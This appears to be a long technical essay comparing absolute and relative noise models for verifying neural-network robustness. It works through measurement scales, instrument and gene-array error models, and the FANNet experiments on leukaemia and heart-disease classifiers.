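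| Sample | Absolute tolerance | Relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 8) | 0.5 | 5.6% |
| (100, 80) | 9.5 | 10.6% |
| (1000, 800) | 99.5 | 11.1% |

From the first row to the second, the absolute tolerance rises by a factor of 19 instead of 10, and the relative tolerance almost doubles. From the second to the third, the network behaves almost like one without biases. According to the 2019 paper, networks with small biases, including ReLU networks near the start of training, nearly obey the scaling rule except for samples very close to zero.

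Large biases can make the scaling rule fail completely. The toy classifier has a constant of 210, and halving its readings from (120, 80) to (60, 40) raises the absolute tolerance from 5 to 55 units and the relative tolerance from 5 to 110 per cent. Standardisation has a similar effect, because subtracting the mean from each reading acts as a bias. If a bias-free network receives standardised inputs, the rule holds for those inputs but generally not for the raw readings.

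### The unit and the zero point

A percentage of a value depends on where the scale puts its zero. Suppose that a network changes its answer when the temperature exceeds 25 °C, and that the thermometer reads 20 °C. The same situation looks different on three scales:

| Scale | Reading | Boundary | Absolute tolerance | Relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 20 | 25 | 5 | 25% |
| Fahrenheit | 68 | 77 | 9 | 13.2% |
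| Kelvin | 293.15 | 298.15 | 5 | 1.7% |

The absolute tolerances are the same quantity in different units, since a difference of 5 degrees Celsius is a difference of 9 degrees Fahrenheit, but the relative tolerances are not. If the new scale is x′ = αx + β, with α positive, an absolute tolerance of a becomes αa, and the relative tolerance becomes αa/|αx + β|. If β is zero, α cancels and the percentage stays the same. Otherwise, the percentage changes by a factor that depends on the reading. At 0 °C, relative noise leaves the Celsius reading unchanged, whereas noise of 10 per cent moves the equivalent reading of 32 °F by 3.2 degrees.

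In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) distinguished ratio scales from interval scales. On a ratio scale, such as length or weight, zero means none of the quantity, and the only permitted change is to multiply all values by a constant. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, the zero is a convention, so one can also add a constant. Stevens wrote that it is meaningless to call one value on an interval scale twice another, or any other proportion of it. He thought absolute temperature was probably a ratio scale. He allowed logarithms only on ratio scales, which fits the earlier result that relative noise is absolute noise on the logarithm.

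Calendar dates are another of his interval scales, while lengths of time form a ratio scale. A network might receive a patient's year of birth, 1970, or the patient's age, 50. One per cent noise changes the year of birth by almost 20 years and the age by half a year, though both inputs carry the same information.

*Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes a test by Roberts (1985) that does not name types of scale. Under this test, a statement is meaningful if its truth does not change when one permitted scale replaces another. "This network tolerates 20 per cent noise in temperature" fails because it is true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that current uses of Stevens's categories ignore the classical criticisms and decades of work on data analysis. This objection does not affect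 the table above, because the table is based on arithmetic.

The zero point can also change which input looks most sensitive. Suppose the same network changes its answer if air pressure falls by 10 per cent, from 1,000 to 900 hectopascals. The network tolerates 25 per cent noise in temperature when it is measured in Celsius, so pressure looks more sensitive. In kelvin, that tolerance is only 1.7 per cent, which makes temperature look more sensitive.

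Absolute noise applies one number to every input, so changing the unit of a single input can change which network appears more tolerant. In the example with networks P and Q, measuring the second input in a unit ten times smaller turns the sample (10, 1) into (10, 10) and moves Q's boundary from 0.5 to 5. Q's absolute tolerance also rises from 0.5 to 5 and overtakes P's, which is still 2. The relative tolerances remain 20 per cent for P and 50 per cent for Q. Absolute noise therefore needs the units of different inputs to be comparable. Relative noise avoids this requirement but needs every input to have a true zero.

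### Relative noise after standardisation

Testers often deal with mixed units by standardising the inputs, so that x becomes z = (x − mean)/SD, where SD is the standard deviation. If relative noise affects the raw value first, the network receives the noise in a different form. Write p for the noise as a fraction, positive or negative. The raw value changes by px, so z changes by px/SD. Since x = mean + z × SD,

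change in z = p × (z + mean/SD)

Naseer's procedure follows this order. If a tester took the percentage of the standardised value instead, the change would be p × z, without the mean/SD term.

That term can be large, and it differs from input to input. The heart-disease data in the UCI Machine Learning Repository include four examples: age in years, resting blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre, and ST depression, which is the amount by which exercise lowers one stretch of the patient's electrocardiogram compared with rest. Epistasis Lab (2020) published the means, standard deviations and extremes for the 303 patients. The last three columns of the table, calculated from those figures, show how many standard deviations 10 per cent noise can move each input.

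| Input | Mean | SD | Mean/SD | At the lowest value | At the mean | At the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 54.37 | 9.08 | 5.99 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Blood pressure | 131.62 | 17.54 | 7.50 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Cholesterol | 246.26 | 51.83 | 4.75 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| ST depression | 1.04 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

A patient with a blood pressure of 145 has z = 0.76, so the formula gives a change in z of up to 0.1 × (0.76 + 7.50) = 0.83 for noise of 10 per cent. A direct calculation gives the same result, because 10 per cent of 145 is 14.5 units, and 14.5/17.54 = 0.83.

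At the mean, the same percentage of noise disturbs blood pressure about 8.4 times as much as ST depression, relative to how much each varies between patients, because blood pressures are large compared with their spread. Even the lowest blood pressure in the data, 94, is more than five standard deviations above zero, whereas ST depression has a standard deviation larger than its mean. ST depression is also a difference between two measurements, so its percentage noise does not reflect the size of those measurements.

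Absolute noise on the standardised inputs would disturb all four inputs equally, since it is the same as noise on the raw inputs scaled to each feature's standard deviation. Absolute noise on the raw values would be unequal in the opposite direction, because an error of 5 units is 0.10 standard deviations of cholesterol but 4.3 standard deviations of ST depression.

### Which input looks most sensitive

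These differences affect conclusions about the network itself. Imagine a linear network that adds up the four standardised inputs with equal weights and raises the alarm if the sum exceeds 1. For a patient with average values, the sum is 0, so noise has to raise it by 1. The linear formulas give three tolerances for this patient:

- Absolute noise on the raw inputs: 0.95 units
- Absolute noise on the standardised inputs: 0.25 standard deviations
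- Relative noise on the raw inputs: 5.2 per cent

When the noise just reaches the boundary, the four inputs contribute the following shares of the change:

| Input | Absolute, raw | Absolute, standardised | Relative, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 11% | 25% | 31% |
| Blood pressure | 5% | 25% | 39% |
| Cholesterol | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| ST depression | 82% | 25% | 5% |

The network gives all four standardised inputs the same weight, but a tester who added absolute noise to the raw values would call ST depression by far the most sensitive input, and one who used relative noise would call it the least sensitive. The tester has to divide each input's effect by the amount of noise that input received before attributing the ranking to the network.

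Under relative noise, the ranking also changes from patient to patient. In the patient with the highest ST depression, that input receives up to 0.53 standard deviations of noise, almost as much as blood pressure receives in the patients with the lowest blood pressure. But ST depression is zero in 99 of the 303 patients, so relative noise cannot change it. For these patients, a test with relative noise would show no sensitivity to ST depression, even if the network gave it a hundred times the weight of any other input.

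## The case for relative noise and the objections to it

Switching from absolute to relative noise can reverse the ranking of two networks, so a tester who reports noise as a percentage needs a reason to believe that real errors grow in proportion to the input's value. *Considering the Impact of Noise on Machine Learning Accuracy* (Naseer, Bhatti and colleagues, 2024) defends relative noise by arguing that noise affects raw inputs while most studies add it to normalised ones, that a single fixed limit does not suit inputs with different ranges, and that real noise is small compared with the value it disturbs. These claims are mostly true, but it is much less clear that they favour relative noise over absolute noise with a sensible limit for each input.

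### Noise disturbs the raw input

Naseer objects that adding noise after normalisation treats the raw value as noise-free, although a blood pressure monitor's error is present in the reading before normalisation.

For absolute noise, it makes no difference whether the noise is added before or after the inputs are scaled, provided the limit is converted to match. Subtracting the mean does not affect the size of a change, and dividing by the standard deviation (SD) only rescales it, so a limit of e on the standardised input is exactly a limit of e × SD on the raw input. With min-max scaling, the raw limit is e × range. Under either scaling method, the tests on raw and scaled inputs allow the same noisy readings and so give the same answer. In the heart-disease data from earlier, noise of 0.1 on the standardised inputs means raw noise of 0.91 years of age, 1.75 units of blood pressure, 5.18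 units of cholesterol and 0.12 units of ST depression.

A study that adds absolute noise to normalised inputs effectively adds feature-scaled noise to the raw inputs. The remaining dispute is whether the noise limit should depend on how much a feature varies between patients or on the individual patient's value.

For some features, the choice between a fixed limit and relative noise hardly matters. A fixed limit of 10 per cent of the mean blood pressure allows 13.2 units of noise for every patient, while relative noise of 10 per cent allows 9.4 units for the patient with the lowest reading and 20 for the one with the highest. The two limits never differ by more than a factor of about 1.5. For ST depression, however, the fixed limit is 0.10 units, while relative noise ranges from zero to 0.62.

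The equivalence fails if normalisation does more than shift and rescale. Some programs clip the result between 0 and 1, and some take logarithms. Others divide each sample by its own total, so that (100, 300) becomes (0.25, 0.75). If an error raises the first raw reading from 100 to 200, the network receives (0.4, 0.6), so an error in one raw input changes both normalised inputs. Limiting the noise on each normalised input separately cannot reproduce this linked change. In such cases Naseer's advice to start from the raw reading is sound, but it applies to absolute noise as much as to relative noise.

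Feature-scaled noise also has the weakness that each patient's noise limit depends on the other patients in the dataset, whereas a relative limit depends only on the patient's own reading. If a hospital admits a more varied group of patients and the standard deviation of their blood pressures doubles, e × SD doubles too, even though the monitor is as accurate as before. With min-max scaling, a typing error that records one blood pressure as 1,200 instead of 120 widens the range from 106 to 1,106 units and raises every patient's noise limit about tenfold.

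A normalised noise level is also easy to misread. Naseer describes the inputs as scaled between 0 and 1, but the algorithm in her dissertation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A noise level of 0.01 would be 1.06 units of blood pressure under the first method and 0.18 under the second.

### Inputs with different ranges

If some raw inputs run into the thousands and others stay below ten, absolute noise needs more than one limit. Naseer and colleagues therefore consider the usual norms hard to apply to raw data and propose relative noise instead. But normalisation already solves this problem, because a single limit on the normalised inputs gives each feature its own limit in raw units.

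The argument about raw inputs counts against adding noise to normalised values, and the argument about ranges counts against using a single limit for all raw values. Neither counts against adding noise to raw values with a separate absolute limit for each input, such as 3 units for blood pressure and 0.1 degrees for body temperature.

The chapter's worked example does not distinguish the two noise models either. With inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, absolute noise of 0.01 changes an input of 10,000 by 100 units and an input of 100 by 1 unit. Both changes are 1 per cent of the value, so relative noise of 1 per cent would produce the same errors. Naseer and colleagues consider the error of 1 unit very likely and the error of 100 units possibly unrealistic, and conclude that the absolute noise model is unsuitable. If 100 units is too much for an input of 10,000, the same objection applies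 to relative noise, and the 11 per cent that their leukaemia network tolerates would change that input by 1,100 units.

A better example to support relative noise would use two values of one feature. If a feature ranges from 0 to 10,000, noise of 0.01 on the normalised input is always 100 units, which is 1 per cent of a reading of 10,000 but 100 per cent of a reading of 100. Relative noise of 1 per cent would be only 1 unit for the smaller reading. Whether this is an improvement depends on how accurately the instrument measures small values.

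Setting a separate absolute limit for each input requires information that testers may not have. The manual of a blood pressure monitor states its accuracy, but the leukaemia data contain 7,129 gene readings per patient, and someone would have to repeat measurements to find the error of each one the network uses. Relative noise needs only one number, which has no unit and which a doctor can understand without knowing how the network normalises its inputs.

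This convenience seems to be the best argument for relative noise when nobody knows much about the sensors, although it doesn't make the percentage correct. Noise of 5 per cent may be far more than a laboratory balance produces and far less than the error of a cheap step counter. Medical datasets also contain inputs that are not measurements, such as the codes 1 to 4 for types of chest pain, and neither relative nor absolute noise is meaningful for these.

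### Small noise and proportional noise

Naseer writes that noise is in practice much smaller than the input, and that the factor of 0.01 in her formula, nᵢ = 0.01 × p × xᵢ, ensures this. But the factor only converts the percentage p into a fraction, so at p = 40, one of the levels she tests, the noise can be 40 per cent of the input.

Small noise need not be proportional to the reading. An error of 1 unit is less than 1 per cent of every reading above 100, but it is still an absolute error. Quantisation, one of Naseer's own examples of noise, is also absolute. It is the error from storing a reading with a limited number of digits. A device that rounds to the nearest whole unit can be wrong by 0.5 whether it shows 3 or 3,000.

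Some instruments produce negative readings. *Method for determining measurement error for gene expression microarrays*, a United States patent application published in 2002, notes that measurements of gene activity come out negative when the background noise exceeds the signal. Relative noise below 100 per cent leaves out such errors because it cannot turn a positive value negative, though this may seem an advantage for quantities such as weights and concentrations.

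Naseer and colleagues also cite their results in favour of relative noise. With it, they could see that the leukaemia network was biased towards one class and that some inputs were more sensitive than others, but they could see neither with noise based on the usual norms. They suspect this was because the network had low robustness to norm-based noise. That is plausible, because they measured robustness in steps of 0.01 and the network's tolerance was smaller than one step. Finer steps might have revealed the same differences. In any case, a noise model can expose differences between inputs well without resembling the errors of any sensor.

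### How instrument error depends on the reading

Manufacturers often state an instrument's accuracy as a percentage of the reading plus a percentage of full scale, the largest value it can show. Suppose a pressure gauge has a full scale of 1,000 units and an accuracy of 0.5 per cent of the reading plus 0.1 per cent of full scale, which is always 1 unit.

| Reading | Largest error | Share of the reading |
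|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 unit | undefined |
| 10 | 1.05 units | 10.5% |
| 100 | 1.5 units | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 6 units | 0.6% |

To cover this gauge's stated error at a reading of 10, a relative test has to use noise of 10.5 per cent. At a reading of 1,000, that is 105 units, or 17.5 times the stated error. An absolute test has to use noise of 6 units to cover the stated error at 1,000. At a reading of 10, that is 5.7 times the stated error. Both tests are therefore too harsh at some readings, and for this gauge the relative test is worse.

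Some physical noise has a size that does not depend on the signal. The random motion of electrons in a resistor produces a fluctuating voltage whose typical size is √(4kTRB), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature, R the resistance and B the width of the frequency range that the circuit passes. For 1,000 ohms at 300 kelvin and 10,000 hertz, this is about 0.41 microvolts, which is 0.04 per cent of a 1-millivolt signal and 4 per cent of a 10-microvolt signal.

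Noise in light sensors falls between absolute and relative noise, because the absolute error grows with the signal while the relative error shrinks. The sensors count photons, which arrive at random, so a count that averages N has a standard deviation of √N. At 100 photons the typical error is 10, or 10 per cent, and at 10,000 photons it is 100, or 1 per cent.

Proportional errors usually come from an error in the gain, the factor by which an instrument multiplies what it measures. If a scale's gain is 2 per cent too high, it adds 2 grams to a weight of 100 grams and 20 grams to a weight of 1 kilogram. Speckle, the grain in radar and ultrasound images, is also roughly proportional to brightness.

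All of these errors fit the weighted limit |nᵢ| ≤ ε × wᵢ from earlier. The table shows what happens to each when the reading becomes 100 times larger.

| Source of error | Weight wᵢ | Growth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal noise, rounding | 1 | None |
| Photon counting | √\|xᵢ\| | 10 times |
| Fluctuating gain | \|xᵢ\| | 100 times |

### Two kinds of error in gene readings

Gene-expression arrays are a useful test of relative noise, because the leukaemia network took its inputs from them. An array is a chip with thousands of spots, each of which captures molecules from one gene. The brightness of a spot indicates how active, or "expressed", the gene is. Rocke and Durbin (2001), in *A model for measurement error for gene expression arrays*, proposed an error model that depends on the expression level. In the notation of the patent application, the model is

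y = α + μ exp(η) + ε

where y is the reading, μ is the true expression level, α is the average background brightness, and η and ε are random errors with mean zero. The term ε is additive noise and has the same spread at every level. The factor exp(η) is multiplicative noise, so its effect grows with μ.

Huber, von Heydebreck and Vingron (2004), in *Error models for microarray intensities*, derive a nearly identical model from general assumptions about instruments.

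1. The reading depends on the true quantity and on many other conditions, such as the sensitivity of the scanner and the efficiency of the chemical reactions. For a well-built instrument, it is close to a baseline plus a gain times the true quantity.
2. The other conditions vary a little from one measurement to the next, so the baseline and the gain vary too. Each variation is the sum of many small effects and roughly follows a bell curve.
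3. A change in the baseline shifts every reading by the same amount, whatever the true quantity. A change in the gain shifts it in proportion to the true quantity.

Little in this derivation is specific to genes, which suggests that most instruments have both kinds of error. Absolute noise leaves out the varying gain, and relative noise leaves out the varying baseline. Huber and colleagues also show that if the true quantity itself varies between patients in this additive and multiplicative way, the readings still follow approximately the same kind of model, with different constants.

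The variance of a reading is σ² + S²μ², where σ is the standard deviation of the additive error and S is the relative standard deviation at high expression levels. *Method for determining measurement error for gene expression microarrays* works through an example with σ = 1, S = 0.1 and a background of 10. The formula gives these typical errors:

| Expression level μ | Standard deviation of the error | Share of μ |
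|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | undefined |
| 3.33 | 1.05 | 32% |
| 10 | 1.41 | 14% |
| 30 | 3.16 | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Up to a level of σ/(3S), here 3.33, the additive error accounts for at least 90 per cent of the variance, so absolute noise is a good description. From 3σ/S upwards, here 30, the proportional error accounts for at least 90 per cent, so relative noise is a good description. Neither is a good description between those levels. According to the patent application, the proportional rule must fail at low levels because it would wrongly imply that the instrument measures an inactive gene without any error.

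For an inactive gene, how well relative noise matches the real error depends on the background. The gene in this example has an average reading of 10, so relative noise of 10 per cent on the raw reading adds 1 unit, which happens to match the real error. With a background of 100 and the same σ, relative noise would add 10 units, ten times the real error. If the laboratory subtracts the background first, relative noise adds almost nothing.

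Where relative noise fits the instrument's error, the noise a network tolerates can be compared directly with that error. According to Huber and colleagues, the relative standard deviation of the gain is typically below 20 per cent for these arrays. If it were 10 per cent for a particular gene, about 27 per cent of readings would be off by more than 11 per cent, the most the leukaemia network tolerates. An error of that size would change the label only if it moved the sample towards another class.

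### Does the model fit the leukaemia data?

The patent application describes a way of finding the noisy region of an array without repeated measurements. The analyst starts with the lowest 10 per cent of readings, calculates their centre and spread, and sets a cutoff a few spreads above the centre. The analyst then repeats the calculation on all readings below the cutoff until the set stops changing. The inventors applied this method to 72 arrays from leukaemia patients, the same collection that supplied the network's 38 training samples and 34 test samples. The cutoff was almost the same whether they started with the lowest 1, 5, 10 or 20 per cent of readings, but it varied considerably from one array to another.

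This makes it difficult to say whether percentages suit the network's inputs. Naseer and colleagues give the scale of the raw values as hundreds to thousands, but a value of several hundred could be well above the noise on one array and close to it on another. A reading can also be above the cutoff and still be below the proportional region. In the example with a background of 10, inactive genes mostly give readings below 13, but the proportional region starts only at 40.

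Researchers have also disagreed on the error model. Šášik, Calvo and Corbeil (2002), in *Statistical analysis of high-density oligonucleotide arrays*, proposed a multiplicative noise model for the make of array that produced the leukaemia data, which is closer to Naseer's assumption. *Modeling gene expression measurement error* (2003) cautions that the true model behind such readings is generally unknown, and that analysts who assume a simple model risk choosing the wrong one. Relative noise is thus a defensible approximation for strongly expressed genes, but it probably makes the test too easy for weakly expressed ones.

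### A scale that covers both kinds of error

Relative noise on a positive input is the same as absolute noise on its logarithm. Huber and colleagues use a function that does the same job for the two-component model:

h = arsinh((y − α) / β), with β = σ/S

The inverse hyperbolic sine, arsinh, is close to a straight line near zero and close to a logarithm (plus a constant) for large values. Unlike the logarithm, it is also defined for zero and negative readings. On this scale, the noise has approximately the same spread at every expression level. In the example, where β is 10, an absolute limit of 0.1 on h allows a background-corrected reading of 0 to move by about 1 unit up or down, and a reading of 1,000 to move between about 905 and 1,105.

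The same paper illustrates the problem with logarithms at low levels by simulating two genes, one always twice as active as the other, with σ = 1 and S = 0.1. The difference between their logarithms was correct on average but varied widely when both genes were weak. The difference on the arsinh scale had a steady spread but understated the contrast between weak genes. The two measures agreed once the weaker gene's level exceeded about ten times the additive noise.

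### Errors that move together

A varying gain is the main physical reason for proportional noise, but it often affects many inputs at once. If a scanner reads an array 5 per cent too brightly, all the gene readings rise by about 5 per cent, apart from the background. Relative noise also allows one reading to rise by 5 per cent while another falls by 5 per cent, which a shared change in gain would not cause.

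This can make the test far too pessimistic. The network f = x₁ − x₂ from earlier tolerates only 0.05 per cent relative noise at the sample (1000, 999). But if one scanner produced both readings and its gain were the only source of error, the error would multiply both inputs by the same positive number. It would never reverse their order, however large it was, so the network would be perfectly robust.

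The reply is that separate errors also occur. For instance, two genes can differ in how well their molecules attach to the chip, and this difference can vary between experiments. A proof that covers the full box of relative noise also covers a shared gain error of up to the same percentage, because the shared errors form a line inside the box. A tester can go wrong, however, by treating a low relative tolerance as a prediction of how the network will perform with a real scanner.

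### What recent studies use, and why

Absolute noise is popular largely because early work used it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) says the L-infinity norm is widely used in verification because it matches the noise level in the fast gradient sign method, an early attack that changes every input by the same amount. The survey also lists disturbances that don't come from attacks, including weather, blur and signal noise.

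*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives sensor noise as one reason for verifying networks, then adopts the L-infinity norm because other verification research does. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) cites classic studies that added Gaussian noise to each feature. Its own method is meant for small clinical datasets on which several models look equally accurate. The method repeatedly adds noise to only the data used for choosing between models, then selects the model with the most consistent predictions.

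*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) comes closest to Naseer's complaint. It points out that most ways of disturbing inputs originated in work on images, and calls for methods that respect the valid values of each table. Its software, AURORA, uses penalties based on distance to separate valid disturbances from invalid ones. The paper argues for realistic limits on each feature, which need not be percentages. None of these reasons depends on how a sensor's error changes with its reading, so they do not support relative noise and do little to defend a common absolute limit.

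### Deliberate attackers

An attacker who can edit the stored data can make changes that need not resemble sensor noise. They can replace a zero with a small number, which relative noise cannot do, so a network with a high relative tolerance may still be easy to fool.

The risk of being noticed often restrains an attacker, which gives relative noise some appeal. A clerk checking a table is more likely to notice that 5 has become 55 than that 1,005 has become 1,055. Naseer and colleagues observe that research on attacks often requires the noise to be smaller than the input so that it escapes attention. Relative noise below 100 per cent meets this condition for every non-zero input. But relative noise cannot change an input of zero, even though a clerk may also miss a zero that has become 0.1.

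Audio research has a compromise between relative and absolute noise. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) lets an attacker change every value in a recording by up to the same amount, set in decibels relative to the recording's peak. At −40 decibels the limit is 1 per cent of the peak, so if the peak is 0.5, every value can change by up to 0.005, including the zeros in a silent passage. Doubling the volume doubles the limit, as with relative noise, but the limit is absolute within a single recording.

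### When each model fits

The most direct way to choose between absolute and relative noise is to take repeated measurements at low, medium and high levels and compare the spread of the readings at each level. The noise is absolute if the spread stays the same across levels, and relative if it grows in proportion to the reading. Blank samples can reveal the error near zero, but *Method for determining measurement error for gene expression microarrays* says that repeated measurements are necessary at high levels, because a single high reading may be due to a high true value or to a large error.

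Absolute noise, with a separate limit for each input, is suitable when rounding, thermal noise or a drifting baseline causes most of the error. It also suits readings near zero and attackers who can overwrite stored values. Relative noise suits positive readings on a scale with a true zero, when they lie well above the instrument's noise floor and most of the error comes from the gain. If an input varies little between samples, either model works. For example, 1 per cent relative noise gives body temperatures from 35 to 41 °C limits of 0.35 to 0.41 degrees, so a fixed limit of 0.4 degrees is nearly the same test.

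When both kinds of error matter, the tester can combine them:

|nᵢ| ≤ k × (eᵢ + sᵢ|xᵢ|)

Here eᵢ is the fixed part of the instrument's error, sᵢ is the proportional part as a fraction, and k is the noise level. Suppose the monitor behind the toy blood pressure classifier is accurate to 1 unit plus 1 per cent of the reading. For the patient with readings of 120 and 80, the errors can reach 2.2 and 1.8 units, or 4 in total. The sum has to rise by 10 to reach the boundary, so the network tolerates k = 2.5, or two and a half times the monitor's stated error. Like a percentage, k is a single number without a unit, but it shows directly whether the monitor is accurate enough for the network.

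Feature-scaled noise is the natural fallback when the sensors' errors are unknown and some inputs have no true zero. It scales each error to how much the feature normally varies, which is reasonable for comparing networks trained on the same dataset. To predict how often a network will fail with a particular instrument, the tester still needs that instrument's error.

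## Experiments that measured tolerance with relative noise

The leukaemia network's tolerance of ±11 per cent comes from FANNet, a method that Naseer and colleagues built to find how much relative noise a trained network can tolerate. Naseer later applied an improved version to a heart disease network, and she and her co-authors also tested the leukaemia network with relative and norm-based noise side by side. The experiments give usable percentages for two small networks, but they are much weaker evidence that relative noise is the better measure, because the side-by-side test did not use comparable amounts of the two kinds of noise.

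### How FANNet finds a tolerance

FANNet uses a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. Here the rule is that noise must not change a correct label. Naseer describes the procedure as follows.

1. The tester translates the trained network into the model checker's language and confirms that this copy gives the right labels without noise.
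2. The tester chooses a wide range of whole percentages, such as −40 to +40.
3. The model checker picks a percentage for each input and changes the raw value by that percentage. With noise of −7 per cent, a reading of 500 becomes 465.
4. The model standardises the noisy values, using the mean and standard deviation of the training data.
5. The network computes a label from the standardised values.
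6. If the label is wrong, the model checker records the noise as a counterexample. The tester then narrows the range and goes back to step 3.
7. When no combination of percentages changes the label of any correctly classified sample, the current range is the network tolerance.

Since each input has its own noise percentage, the number of combinations grows quickly as the range widens. The heart-disease network had four noisy inputs. A range of ±1 per cent allows three values for each (−1, 0 and +1), or 3⁴ = 81 combinations, while ±10 per cent allows 21 values, or 21⁴ = 194,481 combinations. FANNet's model has one state for every pairing of a combination with a label, plus a starting state, so with two labels it grows from 163 states to 388,963. The average check took about 430 seconds at ±1 per cent and 87,800 seconds, just over a day, at ±10 per cent.

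The improved version, FANNet+, treats the noise as an unknown between two limits instead of listing the combinations, so its model needs only three states (the start and one for each label). At ±10 per cent noise, the check took about 15 seconds.

### The leukaemia network

The network has one hidden layer of 20 neurons and distinguishes acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) from acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). Each patient's record contains 7,129 gene readings, from which Naseer and colleagues used a standard selection method to pick five that help predict the label without duplicating one another. The network correctly labelled all 38 training samples and 32 of the 34 test samples (94.12 per cent).

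At ±11 per cent, all 32 of those patients kept their labels. Naseer also lists the result for each patient at three higher noise levels, which gives these totals:

| Noise | Samples that failed, of 32 | Share still robust |
|---|---|---|
| ±11% | 0 | 100% |
| ±20% | 3 | 91% |
| ±30% | 5 | 84% |
| ±40% | 8 | 75% |

Most of the patients therefore tolerate noise several times the reported minimum, and some kept their label even at ±50 per cent. The minimum is low because of three patients. Without them in the test set, the same network would have had a tolerance of at least 20 per cent.

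### Whole percentages and few patients

At ±11 per cent, in whole percentages, there are 23⁵, or about 6.4 million, noisy versions of each patient's inputs. A proof that covers them all is equivalent to an exhaustive test, which an ordinary computer can run on a network this small. Naseer compared the model checker with plain testing at ranges of 1 to 7 per cent. Testing was faster, although its running time grew more steeply as the range widened.

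Neither approach tests noise between whole percentages. Suppose a network gives the wrong label only when a reading lies between 1,053 and 1,057, and the patient's reading is 1,000. Noise of 5 per cent gives 1,050 and noise of 6 per cent gives 1,060, so the check misses the error. A few ReLUs are enough to produce such a narrow band. But if the scores are linear across the whole perturbation set, the worst case is always at a corner, where every input changes by its full percentage, and the check includes the corners. A missed failure therefore seems unlikely in a network with 20 hidden neurons, though a check of whole percentages cannot exclude it. FANNet+ also found a tolerance of 11 per cent. If its unknown can take any value between its limits, that result also covers noise between whole percentages.

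Testing noise only in whole-percent steps also makes the measured tolerance coarse. A network that first fails at 11.1 per cent and one that first fails at 11.9 per cent both have a recorded tolerance of 11. If two networks have recorded tolerances of 11 and 12, the true difference could be close to zero or close to two percentage points.

The number of patients is a more serious limit. If the 32 patients are a random sample of those the network will later be used on, and a share q of all such patients have a lower tolerance than the lowest among the 32, the chance that the sample includes none of that group is (1 − q)³². This falls to 5 per cent when q is 8.9 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of future patients with a tolerance below the lowest measured is about 9 per cent. On average the share would be 1 in 33, or 3 per cent. The ±11 per cent found for these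 32 patients is therefore only a rough guide to the tolerance of future patients.

### What the gene readings are

The percentages also depend on the scale of the readings. Naseer and colleagues took their data from a file called leukemia_big.csv and do not state whether its values are raw brightness readings or transformed ones.

The effect of 11 per cent noise depends on whether the file contained raw readings, logarithms or standardised values. A raw reading of 1,024 would vary between 911 and 1,137. If the file contained base-2 logarithms, the same reading would appear as 10 and vary between 8.9 and 11.1. Those limits correspond to raw readings of 478 and 2,195, so the raw reading could more than double. If the file contained standardised values, an average reading would be zero and would receive no noise.

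The figures that Naseer later published for five genes from the same dataset suggest that the values were raw readings. The variances she gives for the training patients correspond to standard deviations of about 108 to 2,352, whereas logarithms or standardised values would have standard deviations of a few units at most. She also describes the unnormalised values as hundreds to thousands. The 11 per cent therefore probably means 11 per cent of the measured brightness, but anyone repeating the study from the cited file should check its scale first.

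Some raw readings may be negative, but FANNet's formula still works for them, since the percentages run equally far in both directions.

### The heart-disease network

Naseer used FANNet+ on a network that predicts whether a patient's blood vessels are narrowing. The network has three hidden layers and 622 parameters (weights and constants). It takes 13 features, four of which she treats as continuous. She added noise only to these four because she considered real noise much more likely to affect a measurement than a category. The network was trained on 261 patients and labelled 36 of 42 test patients (86 per cent) correctly.

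| Noise on the four continuous features | Samples that failed, of 36 | Share still robust |
|---|---|---|
| ±2% | 5 | 86% |
| ±5% | 8 | 78% |
| ±8% | 10 | 72% |
| ±10% | 13 | 64% |

The network tolerance was below 1 per cent, the smallest noise level tested. At the average values in the dataset, 1 per cent is 1.3 units of blood pressure and 2.5 units of cholesterol, so very small errors can change the label of at least one patient. But 31 of the 36 patients kept their label at ±2 per cent, and well over half kept it at ±10 per cent, so the network tolerance alone gives a misleading impression of the typical patient. Adding noise to the other nine features could only have lowered the measured tolerance.

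At about 10 per cent noise, the heart network fails on 13 of 36 patients and the leukaemia network fails on none. This does not establish that the heart network learned its task less well, because the same percentage can be a much harsher test of one network than of the other. Ten per cent of an average blood pressure is 0.75 standard deviations, whereas 10 per cent of an average gene reading is only 0.1 standard deviations if the gene's mean and standard deviation are equal.

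### One class and one direction

In the original leukaemia study, every failure that Naseer and colleagues found was an AML patient misclassified as ALL. About 70 per cent of the training patients had ALL, and they concluded that this imbalance had biased the network. FANNet+ collected many more counterexamples and found that ALL patients were also misclassified, though rarely. The heart network, whose training classes were split 55 to 45, misclassified inputs from both classes, one somewhat more often than the other. This is the pattern one would expect if imbalance caused the bias, but two networks are not enough to show that it does.

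To test the explanation, Naseer trained ten networks on the full leukaemia training set and ten more after deleting randomly chosen ALL patients until the classes were equal in size. She then applied relative noise of up to ±20 per cent. In the networks trained on the full set, more noise made errors more likely for AML patients but not for ALL patients. In the balanced networks, the classes were about equally robust at low noise, but ALL was less robust at high noise. In a separate experiment, she again deleted ALL patients at random, but AML remained the less robust class. The balanced training sets had only about 22 patients, so the outcome may well depend on which patients remained.

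The counterexamples also suggested that the fifth gene was insensitive to positive noise, because the first study found no failure in which that gene's reading had gone up. FANNet+ later found a few, which is possible because errors in the other four genes can outweigh a harmless change in the fifth. With negative noise, however, the classification of AML patients was most sensitive to the fifth gene when Naseer disturbed one gene at a time.

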